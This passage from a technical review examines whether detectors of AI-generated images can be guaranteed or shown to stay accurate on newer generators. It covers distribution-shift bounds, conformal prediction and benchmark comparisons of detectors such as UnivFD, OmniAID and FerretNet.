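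This example even satisfies the covariate shift assumption, which constrains little when the two sources share hardly any images, as with photographs. The researchers prove that covariate shift is not enough for successful learning when combined with either a small distance or a small λ alone. They also examine reweighting, a popular remedy that gives more weight to old images that resemble the new ones. Some pairs of tasks look identical in the training data, yet reweighting greatly improves the classifier on one and makes it much worse on the other.

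### Certificates for any model within a given distance

A different approach is to fix a distance in advance and calculate the worst error on any source within it. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, do this with the Hellinger distance. For sources with densities *p* and *q* it is *H* = √(1 − ∫√(*pq*)), which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If a model's error on the old source is ε and the new source is within distance ρ, then

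error_new ≤ ε + 2(1 − ρ²) · √(ρ²(2 − ρ²)) · √(ε(1 − ε)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2ε),

provided that ρ² ≤ 1 − √ε.

The proof is geometric. The square root of each density acts as a vector of length one, and the overlap ∫√(*pq*) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Multiplying the old vector by the model's loss gives a third vector, whose angle to the old one depends on the old error. The angles from the old vector to the other two limit the angle between those two, which in turn limits the new error. The proof requires no information about the model except its errors on old images.

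For a detector with a 5% error rate, the formula gives the following limits:

| Hellinger distance to the new source | Highest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 12.9% |
| 0.20 | 23.8% |
| 0.30 | 36.9% |
| 0.50 | 66.0% |
| 0.75 | 94.9% |

If a separator shows that total variation is at least 0.90, the Hellinger distance is at least 0.75. In the earlier example, the certificate would therefore allow a miss rate of 95% on the new generator, which is no better than the simpler bound.

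Weber and colleagues extended the formula to finite samples and computed certificates that hold with 99% probability. One certificate is for EfficientNet-B7, a large ImageNet classifier, and they believe it is the first informative guarantee of this kind at that scale. The method also covers AUC, which researchers often report instead of accuracy for detectors.

They also tested the certificates on shifts whose size they knew. In label shift, only the class proportions change, so these determine the distance. They generated 100,000 random sets of proportions for CIFAR-10 and a collection of Yelp reviews, and the measured errors stayed well within the certified limits. For the earlier detector, with a 2% false alarm rate and an 8% miss rate, raising the share of generated images from 50% to 90% increases the error only from 5% to 7.4%. The Hellinger distance for this shift is about 0.32. The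 certificate's upper limit on the error is 40% at that distance, because it covers every shift of that size, including some that are far worse than a change in proportions.

In another experiment the certificate was much tighter. The training images were handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in green and 5 to 9 in red, and the classifier learned to classify them by colour. The researchers then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. If the classifier is always right on the original colours and always wrong on the swapped ones, its true error on a mixture with 10% swapped colours is 10%, and the formula also gives exactly 10%. The worst case can therefore happen when a model has learned a misleading clue and the clue reverses.

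In both experiments the researchers constructed the shift themselves, so they could calculate the distance. A tester who only has images from a new generator would have to estimate it from those images, which Weber and colleagues call largely an open problem. If the generator doesn't exist yet, the tester would have to assume a value.

Some certificates use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far images have to move, on average, to turn one source into the other. This distance can stay small even if the sources share no images, for example when every pixel becomes slightly brighter. Weber and colleagues point out that such certificates require the model and its loss to be smooth, which excludes plain classification error. Calculating how fast a network's output can change is intractable for large networks. In Weber and colleagues' comparison on small artificial problems, the Wasserstein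 certificates grew looser as the networks grew. These certificates may be especially unsuitable for detection, since a detector that reacts to faint traces in the pixels should change its answer when those traces change slightly.

### Algorithms that may decline

Instead of assuming that the new source is close, an algorithm can inspect unlabelled images from it and refuse to give a guarantee when they look too different. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define this precisely. The algorithm receives labelled old examples and unlabelled new ones, and it either rejects or accepts and outputs a classifier. It must meet two conditions:

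- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the algorithm accepts, its classifier has an error of at most ε on the new source.
- Completeness: if the old and new inputs have the same distribution, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

The guarantee requires no assumption about the distribution of the new inputs. But in the basic version, a single rule from a specified class must correctly label both the original and the new inputs.

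One way to build such an algorithm uses a region of disagreement. Suppose the true rule is a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, and the old examples determine its direction to within a small angle. The candidate rules consistent with the old examples disagree only on images near the boundary, and the algorithm counts how many new images lie in that region. If 1% do, all the candidates give the same label to the other 99%, so whichever candidate is correct, the classifier's error on the new images is at most 1%.

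Another method compares moments, which are averages of features and of products of features. The algorithm rejects if any moment up to a chosen degree differs a lot between the old and new inputs. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the old labels. Its guarantee covers rules that lie between two polynomials of that degree that are close on average.

| Class of rule | Distribution of the old inputs | Running time with *d* features |
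|---|---|---|
| Linear, boundary through the origin | Log-concave, with equal spread in all directions | Polynomial in *d*/ε |
| Any linear rule, labels without errors | Standard normal | *d* to the power O(log(1/ε)) |
| Any linear rule | Standard normal, or uniform over lists of ±1 | *d* to the power of about 1/ε² |
| Intersection of ℓ linear rules | Standard normal, or uniform over lists of ±1 | *d* to the power of about ℓ⁶/ε² |
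| Decision tree of size *s* | Uniform over lists of ±1 | *d* to the power O(log(*s*/ε)) |

With 768 features and ε = 5%, the third row gives roughly 768 to the power 400, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Even checking every moment up to degree four would require comparing almost 15 billion numbers. Klivans and colleagues also show that learning convex sets takes longer when the algorithm is able to decline. Ordinary learning algorithms take time exponential in roughly √*d*, while any algorithm that meets the two conditions takes time exponential in *d*.

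*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks that output a number, judged by squared error. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, if the old inputs are bounded and meet a further condition on their spread. It also handles deeper networks of any fixed depth, as long as each unit's output can't change faster than its input, but the running time then grows exponentially in *k*^1.5 · 2^(*t*−1)/ε, where *k* is the number of units in the first hidden layer and *t* is the depth. With 1,000 units, a depth of 12 and ε = 5%, the exponent is over a billion, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The algorithm couldn't certify an existing CLIP model, because it trains its own network and doesn't cover the more complicated layers in vision-language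 models.

A linear probe is a closer match, because a developer could treat the frozen encoder's features as the inputs and use the first row of the table. The old features would then have to follow a log-concave distribution, so they couldn't form several separate clusters, such as one for each generator. A new generator would also have to leave the distribution of features much the same, because the algorithm's acceptance is guaranteed only when the distribution hasn't changed.

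Even when the test accepts the new data, the classifier may be inaccurate. When no rule in the class labels both sources perfectly, the guaranteed error includes a multiple of λ, the joint error from the earlier bound. Klivans and colleagues prove that an error of this order is unavoidable. This is consistent with Garg and colleagues' argument that two new sources can contain identical images with different labels. If a new generator's images have the same features as real photographs, the test may accept them.

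### Guarantees computed for vision-language models

Generalisation bounds for neural networks normally relate error on the training images to error on new images from the same source. They are often so loose that they permit an error of nearly 100%. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives much tighter bounds for CLIP by treating the text prompts as the only thing the developer chooses. A prompt is a short string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 49,000, so there are far fewer possible classifiers than with adjustable weights.

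They used a PAC-Bayes bound, which charges less for choices that seemed likely in advance. A language model, here LLaMA-7B, supplies those likelihoods. If it gives the chosen prompts a probability *P*, and *n* is the number of labelled images, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/*P*) + ln(*n*/δ) + 2)/(2*n* − 1)).

Suppose a developer uses 10,000 labelled images to choose the two prompts that define a detector, and the language model assigns that pair a probability of e⁻⁶⁰. At 95% confidence, the detector's error on new images from the same source is at most 6.1 percentage points above its error on those 10,000. If all pairs of ten-token prompts were equally likely, the simplest version of the bound would allow a gap of about 10.5 points. Unlike an ordinary test set bound, this bound remains valid when the developer chooses the prompts using the same labels.

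For ImageNet with handwritten prompts, the bound was 31.9% and the test error was 25.6%. For CIFAR-10, the researchers simulated excessive prompt engineering by adding whichever token most improved accuracy on the training images. The bound for these prompts was 6.3% and the test error was 2.8%.

The method favours classifiers that are easy to bound, which may not be the most accurate. With 20 labelled images per class on CIFAR-10, a linear probe on CLIP features had a test error of 3.8%, while the searched prompts had 13.8%. But the error bound was 63.4% for the prompts and 259% for the probe, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

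Akinwande and colleagues assume that the encoder was not trained on the images used to choose the prompts, which they acknowledge is hard to verify for CLIP because its training data are private. The most important limit is that the bound applies only to images from one source. If prompts do well on labelled Stable Diffusion images, the theorem gives a guarantee of their accuracy on further Stable Diffusion images, but not on images from a generator outside the labelled set.

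Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, do allow the source to change. They study models that answer in text about images, and replace accuracy with effective mutual information (EMI). Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. EMI is the information that the model's responses carry about the queries, minus the information that the correct responses carry about them. If the relations among image, question and correct response stay the same, the fall in EMI between the old and new sources is at most

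*Ĥ* · (√JS_images + √JS_texts) + 8Δ^¼.

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. *Ĥ* reflects how varied the responses can be. Δ is the sum, over all sources, of the difference between the overall mix of the model's responses and the mix of correct ones. A second theorem doesn't assume that the relations stay the same, and adds a term for each one that might change.

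The researchers tested four LLaVA models on 34 artificial shifts, such as blur and typing errors, and 27 natural ones, which combined new photographs with translated questions. The estimated fall in EMI had a correlation with the estimated bound of 0.75 for artificial shifts and 0.57 for natural ones. EMI was also moderately to strongly correlated with win rate, the share of responses that a judge model prefers to a reference answer.

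Neither result guarantees a detector's accuracy on new images. If a model is always right on old images but swaps the two answers on all new ones, its accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, but its EMI stays the same because its responses still carry full information about the images. The bound also requires Δ, which depends on the correct responses. If half of the new images are generated but a model labels only 10% as generated, the Δ term alone is about 4.5. With two possible answers, EMI can fall by at most 1.4, so the bound is uninformative. Oh and colleagues suggest leaving out the Δ term when the correct responses are unknown. The remaining terms still correlated moderately with the fall in EMI, but they no longer bound it.

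### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about sets of labels instead of single answers. It works with any classifier that produces scores, including zero-shot CLIP:

1. Collect labelled calibration images that the developer did not use for training.
2. Score each one by how poorly its correct label fits, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gives that label.
3. For 90% coverage with *n* images, set the threshold at the score with rank 0.9 · (*n* + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest.
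4. For a new image, output every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

The correct label is then in the set with probability at least 90%. With 99 calibration images, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new image comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks when added to the 99 calibration scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

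This argument requires the calibration images and the test image to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Images drawn independently from one source are exchangeable, but calibration images from old generators and a test image from a new one generally aren't.

For a detector, the output can be "real", "generated", both labels or neither. If the threshold is 0.6, an image with probabilities of 55% and 45% gets both labels, and one with 97% and 3% gets only the first. An output with both labels always contains the right one, so a detector can have high coverage but rarely output a single label. The earlier detector misses 80% of a new generator's images with 99% confidence. On those images, the correct label, "generated", has a score of 0.99, far above the threshold, so the detector outputs only "real". Its coverage on this generator's images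 is therefore at most 20%.

Weighting the calibration images can restore the guarantee in some cases. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) describes weighting as a method for covariate shift where the likelihood ratio is known or can be estimated. The ratio is how common an image is in the new source divided by how common it was in the old one. Each calibration image counts in proportion to its ratio, so the weighted collection resembles the new source. Suppose all the new images are of a kind that made up 1% of the old ones. Calibration images of that kind get a weight of 100 and the rest get zero, which leaves about 10 useful images out of 1,000.

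If the new source contains images that the old one could never produce, no weighting of old images can represent them. If a classifier can tell two generators' images apart with 95% balanced accuracy, the generators overlap by at most 10%, so most of the new generator's images would have few or no old counterparts. Weighting also requires knowing how likely each image is under the new source relative to the old one, which nobody can know for an unreleased generator.

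Sharma and Dutta measured the coverage of conformal prediction on zero-shot models under distribution shift. They set the threshold on ImageNet photographs with a 90% coverage target and applied it unchanged to other test sets. The models were CLIP, OpenCLIP (a version trained on LAION) and SigLIP, which was trained on a different web collection with a different objective. The coverage below is for a score that sums the probabilities of all classes at least as likely as the correct one.

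| Test set | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set | 88.8% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet-R, renditions | 90.1% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 86.1% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to fool a classifier | 81.7% | 64.9% | 73.9% |

These averages mostly look tolerable, partly because the prediction sets grew. CLIP's sets averaged 11.5 labels on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 26.7 on sketches. With a simpler score, 1 minus the label's probability, the sets were smaller, but coverage on ImageNet-A fell to between 29% and 45%.

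Coverage for some classes was far below the average. On sketches, between 10% and 12% of classes had coverage below 70%, a level that a valid method would almost never fall below with 50 images per class, and the worst classes had 0% coverage. Raising the target to 99.9% lifted CLIP's worst class only to 31%, with sets of 453 labels out of 1,000. No statistic the researchers computed on ordinary photographs, such as per-class accuracy or confidence, identified the classes that would fail.

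The same thing could happen with generators. If a new generator supplies 5% of a platform's uploads, and coverage is zero on its images and 90% on everything else, overall coverage is 85.5%. That is close to the figures for sketches and would hardly cause concern.

The 2025 paper *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* introduced a method that uses unlabelled images from the new source to realign the scores. In Sharma and Dutta's reimplementation, it brought average coverage on sketches back to between 89% and 90%, but coverage of the worst class stayed at zero. Using labelled sketches to set a separate threshold for each class was the only approach that helped the worst class much, raising its coverage to 75% for CLIP.

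Some methods weaken the requirement that the source stay the same. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) considers new data that mix the same subgroups in different proportions. In tests with a vision transformer and 26 groups of images, standard conformal prediction missed its target for many mixtures, while the paper's adaptive version met it for most, without knowing which group an image came from. The adaptive version would help a platform if the mix of existing generators changed. But a new generator would add a group, and covering it would require another assumption, such as that generators are drawn from some population.

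Conformal prediction works well with these models when the data source doesn't change. Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* that their version keeps its target coverage on CLIP benchmarks and gives smaller prediction sets when a model's scores vary between prompts.

The model has to stay the same too, because exchangeability applies to the scores. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines eight small language models on four datasets. It reports that changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, or the numerical precision of the weights could break the calibration even though the questions came from the same source. The same reasoning applies to a detector that gets its verdicts from a vision-language model, although the paper tested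 none. If the provider changes how it runs the model, the developer needs to calibrate again, even if no new generator has appeared.

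## How accurate are detectors on images from generators released after training?

No theorem guarantees a detector's accuracy on a generator that doesn't exist yet, so a buyer has to rely on how accurately earlier detectors classified images from newer generators. Some stayed above 95% accuracy, while others did no better than guessing. Scores on standard benchmarks were often a poor guide to which detectors would fail.

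### The recipe from 2023

UnivFD comes from a 2023 paper by Ojha, Li and Lee, *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize across Generative Models*. Detectors had usually been whole neural networks trained on real and generated images. Ojha and colleagues instead trained a linear probe on CLIP's frozen features, with generated images from only one generator, and tested it on images from other generators. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, the frozen features generalised better than networks trained end to end. Many later detectors take the same approach with newer encoders.

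UnivFD ranks images fairly well on collections from its own period. Xu and colleagues measured an AUC of 89.1% on GenImage and 91.8% on AIGCDetectBench, two standard collections from 2023. On nine collections taken mostly from the web and social platforms, its mean AUC was 49.6%, about the same as guessing. On one recent collection its AUC was 11.7%, which means that when a real image was paired with a generated one, UnivFD rated the real image as more likely to be generated about 88% of the time.

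Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, tested UnivFD on 1,000 real photographs and 1,000 images from six generators. It correctly classified 974 of the photographs but only one of the generated images. Some of the generated images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was released in December 2022, before UnivFD, so a detector can miss images even from a generator older than itself.

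### Splitting generators by release date

Researchers usually train a detector on one generator and test it on others from the same period. *SlopeGuard* (2026), for example, reports a mean accuracy of 97.5% on AIGCDetectBench for its own detector, with more than 90% on 16 of the 17 generators. But generators from the same period often share components and training data, so the detector may have learned a shared trace that later generators don't leave.

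A split by release date is stricter. The developer may use only generators released before a cut-off date, and the test uses only those released after it. This reproduces the buyer's situation, because the measured accuracy reflects any errors caused by changes in how generators work between the two periods. The cut-off should also apply to the images the developer uses to pick a threshold or a version of the model, and ideally to the encoder's pretraining data.

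Xu and colleagues compared their method with 11 trained detectors on seven standard benchmarks and eight collections from recent generators. The table gives some of the results. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on real images and accuracy on generated ones.

| Detector | AUC, standard benchmarks | AUC, latest generators | Balanced accuracy, standard benchmarks | Balanced accuracy, latest generators |
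|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 76.0% | 43.5% | 63.2% | 46.2% |
| GAPL | 98.4% | 79.5% | 94.3% | 70.5% |
| PROBE | 98.7% | 79.6% | 92.2% | 71.4% |
| Linear probe on DINOv3, a newer encoder | 97.6% | 87.2% | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| OmniAID | 94.2% | 90.0% | 84.4% | 79.0% |
| SaySee, Xu and colleagues' own method | 99.7% | 96.3% | 98.3% | 87.5% |

PROBE had the highest AUC of the existing detectors on standard benchmarks, but it fell by 19 points on the latest generators. OmniAID was more than four points behind PROBE on the standard benchmarks but did best of the existing detectors on the latest generators. One of the eight recent collections comes from OmniAID's own developers, but without it OmniAID's mean is still 88.8%, the highest of the existing detectors. SaySee replaces the two sentences "an AI-generated image" and "a real image" with many pairs of descriptions and corrects the score for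 effects such as compression. It leads the existing detectors by a wide margin, though its own developers ran the comparison.

The detectors from 2026 may have trained on some of the generators in the recent collections, so for those detectors the collections aren't a strict split by date. Xu and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the features of the vision-language model PE, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the only generator. Its mean AUC was 98.9% on the standard benchmarks and 91.2% on the latest generators.

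### What the broad comparisons found

The widest comparison, *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 detection methods, some in several versions, as their developers had released them, with a threshold of 0.5. The test images came from 12 datasets, which together covered 291 generators. The most accurate method, an ensemble called Community-Forensics, averaged 75.0% over the datasets, or 78.0% excluding two of its released versions. The least accurate averaged 37.5%, and UnivFD averaged 40.7%.

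Some detectors average below 50%, which is what a detector that calls every image real would score on an even mix. Ren and colleagues describe their samples as balanced, but UnivFD's accuracy on one dataset was 0%, probably because some of the datasets contain only generated images. The averages therefore mix ordinary accuracy with the share of generated images detected, and they penalise detectors that rarely label an image as generated more than balanced accuracy would.

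The ranking of the detectors also changed substantially between datasets. Ren and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the detectors rank in the same order on two datasets and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Across pairs of datasets it ranged from 0.01 to 0.87, with a median of 0.52. Between GenImage and MNW, a collection that includes recent commercial generators, it was about 0.23. If detectors' accuracy on old and new images followed a line as closely as ImageNet models' accuracy does on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, these correlations would be close to 1, and the best detector on old images would be a safe choice for new ones. Detectors seem more like the models tested on tissue images from a new hospital, which had very different results there despite having the same accuracy on familiar data.

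Part of the reason is each detector's training data. The detector AIDE has three versions with the same design, each trained on a different dataset. Their accuracies were 99.7%, 98.5% and 98.4% on GenImage, the older benchmark, but about 50 points apart on MNW, so a buyer could not have used the GenImage results to choose among them.

Ren and colleagues also grouped the results by the year each generator came out. Mean accuracy over all detectors was about 79% for generators from 2020 and 2021 and about 38% for those from 2024. It was 87% for the early generator ProGAN, 24% for Midjourney v7 and 18% for Firefly v4. These low figures are probably the share of generated images caught. If detectors catch 38% of generated images and recognise 95% of real ones, their balanced accuracy is 66.5%, which is higher but still poor. The drop is not purely an effect of time, because several detectors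 had trained on older generators such as ProGAN. Some detectors were still almost perfect on recent generators, while many others failed almost completely.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) checked published accuracies of more than 95%. Existing detectors performed poorly on its benchmark, AIGIBench, which covers 25 generation methods, 11 of them from 2024 or later. Two of the web collections in Xu and colleagues' comparison come from this benchmark. UnivFD's AUC on them was 54.2% and 56.7%, while CuRe, a detector from 2026, reached 98.0% and 97.9%. So detectors can reach high scores on a hard benchmark within a year or so, but by then there are newer generators, and a buyer can't tell from those scores how accurate a detector is on their images.

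*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Boulila, Qu and Li, 2026) describes the largest recent competition, which concentrated on image processing. The dataset has 108,750 real images and 185,750 generated ones from 42 generators, with 36 transformations such as cropping, resizing, compression and blur. There were 511 registered participants, and 20 teams submitted valid final solutions. The organisers ranked them by AUC over the whole test set, altered and unaltered images together. This is demanding because heavily compressed photographs are compared with untouched generated images, so a detector whose scores shift under compression gets a lower AUC. However, AUC doesn't measure how many mistakes a detector would make at the threshold it ships with.

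### Did the best accuracy fall from 99.5% to 76%?

Hashmi and colleagues report that the best accuracy fell from 99.5% on generators from 2022 to 76% on those from 2026. They tested twenty detectors from 2023 to 2026 on ten generators released between December 2022 and May 2026. For each detector and generator, they used 100 real images and 100 generated from matching prompts, all resized and cropped to 512 by 512 pixels, and kept the detector's own threshold.

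The table shows balanced accuracy for four of the detectors on seven of the generators. The last column is the average over all twenty generators, calculated from the published results.

| Generator | Year | PROBE (2026) | SICA (2026) | D3 (2025) | FerretNet (2025) | Average of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 99.5% | 95.5% | 81.0% | 50.5% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | 66.0% | 96.0% | 82.5% | 49.0% | 57% |
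| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 93.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 79% |
| FLUX.2 | 2025 | 55.5% | 95.0% | 93.0% | 87.0% | 69% |
| FLUX.2 with the Boreal adapter | 2025 | 51.0% | 70.5% | 76.0% | 98.5% | 62% |
| HiDream-O1 | 2026 | 56.5% | 98.0% | 91.5% | 98.0% | 70% |
| GPT Image 2 | 2026 | 54.0% | 70.0% | 84.0% | 99.5% | 66% |

These results don't show a steady decline. FerretNet scored 98.0% and 99.5% on the two generators from 2026, and on each of the ten generators at least one detector reached 95%. The twenty detectors' average accuracy was slightly higher on the 2026 generators than on the 2022 one. The 99.5% for 2022 is the accuracy of PROBE, which wasn't available until 2026, and the 76% is D3's accuracy on a generator from 2025.

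The reported figures fit a different calculation, which takes each detector's lowest accuracy on any generator released so far and reports the highest of these at each date. PROBE leads at the start with 99.5%. Once Stable Diffusion 3 is included, SICA leads with 95.5%. With all ten generators included, D3 leads with 76.0%, compared with 70.0% for SICA and 49.0% for FerretNet. Hashmi and colleagues name the same three leaders in the same order. If this is what their curve shows, some of the decline is automatic, since a detector's lowest accuracy can never rise when another generator is added.

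A buyer may well care about the lowest score, though. FerretNet would have been an excellent choice for GPT Image 2, but its 49.0% on Stable Diffusion 3 gave no reason to expect that. The individual results are also imprecise because each combination was tested on 200 images. For example, the 95% interval around D3's 76% runs from about 69% to 82%.

Eleven of the twenty detectors in the same data are from 2025 or earlier, so they predate the two 2026 generators, HiDream-O1 and GPT Image 2. Their balanced accuracies on these generators ranged from 49.0% to 99.5%, averaging 67% on HiDream-O1 and 65% on GPT Image 2. Three of the eleven gave nearly every image the same label at their own thresholds, which puts their balanced accuracy near 50%.

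Release dates also don't reflect smaller changes to a generator. Boreal is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that alters an existing generator's output. Anyone can train such an adapter for an open model. Adding Boreal to FLUX.2 lowered SICA's accuracy from 95.0% to 70.5% and D3's from 93.0% to 76.0%, but raised FerretNet's from 87.0% to 98.5%. A detector that passes a test on FLUX.2 may therefore fail on a modified copy released soon after.

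### A smaller decline under a different measure

Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, report a much smaller drop. Their detector, FOX, is a lightly fine-tuned DINOv3 encoder with a small classifier, and 98.4% of its generated training images came from one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Over 33 generators outside the training set, its mean AUC was 96.1%. Over the 14 released after December 2024, it was 93.4%. (The 97.4% in the paper's abstract is for a different set of 14, which includes older generators such as Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2.)

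The two averages imply that FOX's mean AUC on the 19 earlier generators was about 98.1%, almost five points higher than on the newest 14. Most of that gap comes from one generator, FLUX.2 Klein, on which its AUC was 53.6%. Its mean on the other 13 was about 96.5%. Among other detectors trained on the same images, DINO-MAC, which also uses DINOv3, had an AUC of 91.5% over all 33 generators and 85.6% over the newest 14, while SPAI's was about the same on both, at 82.2% and 82.5%.

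This isn't quite a test on generators released after training. Chameleon, the image set the researchers used to choose among saved versions of FOX, was released in December 2024. But the training images include some from GPT-Image-1, which OpenAI released in 2025, so a few of the 14 generators may be older than part of the training data.

Much of the disagreement with Hashmi and colleagues comes from how each group summarised its results. Giakoumoglou and colleagues averaged over generators, while the fall from 99.5% to 76% that Hashmi and colleagues reported appears to follow the lowest score. FOX's lowest AUC was 53.6%, and the average score of Hashmi and colleagues' twenty detectors did not decline between 2022 and 2026. The two studies also used different generators, and many of the twenty detectors were trained on much older images than FOX was.

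A detector can also have a high AUC and low accuracy. FOX had an AUC of 90.0% on images from Adobe's Firefly but was only 58.7% accurate at its threshold of 0.5. It gave most Firefly images higher scores than most photographs, but too many scores were on the same side of 0.5. A better threshold would fix much of this, but finding it takes labelled images from Firefly. Ren and colleagues found other detectors with an AUC above 80% and an accuracy below 50% on the same dataset.

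Giakoumoglou and colleagues also compared each generator with five collections of photographs separately and averaged the five AUCs. Suppose a detector gives one collection of photographs scores around 0.2 and their generated counterparts 0.4, while another collection gets 0.6 and its generated counterparts 0.8. Each AUC could be 100%, although no single threshold works for both, and a platform has to use one threshold for every photograph it receives. Giakoumoglou and colleagues used the same generated images in all five comparisons, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it, because a detector can rank one collection well below the generated images and another only just below them.

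### When file format passes for authenticity

A test set can also reward a detector for recognising file formats, as in the earlier example of the rule "PNG means generated".

To separate the effects of format and authenticity, Xu and colleagues took 150 real and 150 generated images from each of their 24 collections, 7,200 in total. They made four versions of each image: unprocessed, JPEG, WebP, and a simulation of three successive reposts on social platforms. They tested every version of the real images against every version of the generated ones, in 16 pairings. In 12 of these, the real and generated images had different formats. These 12 form six pairs, each with the same two formats swapped between the real and generated images.

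Suppose a detector's AUC is 95% when the real images are JPEGs and the generated ones are unprocessed, and 65% when the formats are swapped. Both tests use the same pictures, so the 30-point difference is due to format alone. The format gap is this difference averaged over the six pairs.

| Detector | Mean AUC, 16 pairings | Format gap (points) | AUC in the worst pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 48.6% | 35.7 | 13.2% |
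| UnivFD | 49.7% | 14.9 | 34.6% |
| AEROBLADE | 66.5% | 14.6 | 48.9% |
| GAPL | 77.6% | 26.4 | 45.7% |
| PROBE | 87.4% | 5.7 | 81.5% |
| OmniAID | 89.0% | 12.7 | 70.3% |
| CuRe | 91.9% | 0.6 | 91.1% |
| Linear probe on DINOv3 | 92.1% | 3.0 | 88.6% |
| SaySee | 97.2% | 2.5 | 94.6% |

NPR had an AUC of 98.6% on GenImage, but in the worst pairing here it scored the generated image higher than the real one only 13% of the time. GAPL also fell below 50%, despite having one of the highest averages on the standard benchmarks. CuRe and the DINOv3 probe changed little, so trained detectors don't necessarily depend on format.

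Xu and colleagues conclude that the detectors with large gaps learned the link between format and label from their training data. That is plausible for most of them, but AEROBLADE has a gap of 14.6 points even though it never trained on generated images. It measures how well an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it) reproduces a picture, and file compression can change that directly. A large gap shows that format affects the score, and the effect for a user is the same whatever the cause.

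Differences in how the images were prepared may also have affected the results by date. In Hashmi and colleagues' test, FerretNet's accuracy rose from 49.0% on Stable Diffusion 3 to 98.5% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the accuracy of another detector, DGS-Net, rose from 42.5% to 94.0%. The two generators belong to the same family and came out in the same year. On the researchers' other test set, which they say also includes Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, FerretNet detected only 40 of 1,000 generated images. A difference in how the images were collected, saved or resized would explain these jumps better than a difference between the two generators. If that is the cause, FerretNet's 99.5% on GPT Image 2 may partly depend on how that set was prepared, and it is weak evidence that FerretNet would detect the same generator's images after they have been posted online.

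### How 93% accuracy can be useless

OmniAID was the most accurate detector on that other test set, which has 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images. It correctly labelled 948 of the real images and 917 of the generated ones, for an accuracy of 93.25%. A newsroom using a detector to certify photographs as authentic might tolerate errors on at most 1% of generated images. Hashmi and colleagues found that, at that limit, most of the twenty detectors, including OmniAID, could certify almost none of the real photographs.

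Hashmi and colleagues want to certify real images, so they define a false positive as a generated image certified as authentic, and recall as the share of real images that the detector certifies. This reverses the usual convention, in which a false positive is a real image that the detector classifies as generated. At its default threshold, OmniAID would wrongly certify 83 of the 1,000 generated images, an error rate of 8.3%. To reduce this to 1%, the newsroom has to raise the score required for "real" until no more than 10 get through. If the remaining fakes score as high as the real photographs, the higher threshold also excludes the photographs.

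A detector can have high accuracy and AUC but zero recall at a 1% error rate. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a detector scores how likely each image is to be real. All 1,000 photographs score between 0.90 and 0.98, 950 generated images score below 0.50, and the other 50 generated images score 0.99. Accuracy is 97.5% at a threshold of 0.50, and the AUC is 95%. A 1% error rate allows only 10 generated images to pass as real, so the threshold must be above 0.99, which rejects every photograph. The 50 high-scoring images have little effect on accuracy and AUC because both measures average over all the images, most of which are easy to classify.

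The result depends on which error has to be rare. A platform that deletes generated images may worry more about deleting real photographs, so it would instead limit the share of real photographs it deletes to 1%. We can't tell from OmniAID's low recall in the newsroom's case how many fakes it would catch under that limit. By default, it flags 5.2% of real photographs, which is too many for a platform where fakes are rare. If 100 of 10,000 uploads were generated, it would catch about 92 of them and flag about 515 real photographs, so roughly 85% of its flags would be wrong.

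Averaging accuracy over the two classes can also hide a detector's failure to catch generated images. Seven of the twenty detectors recognised between 96.2% and 99.5% of the real images but caught at most 5.5% of the generated ones. Their accuracy was around 50%, about the same as random guessing or as FIRE, which caught 998 of the generated images but misclassified every real photograph. A useful certificate would therefore set separate limits on the miss rate for a named generator and the false alarm rate for a named source of photographs, at a threshold fixed beforehand. Hashmi and colleagues propose a detector that either certifies an image or abstains, and they calibrate it to such a limit.

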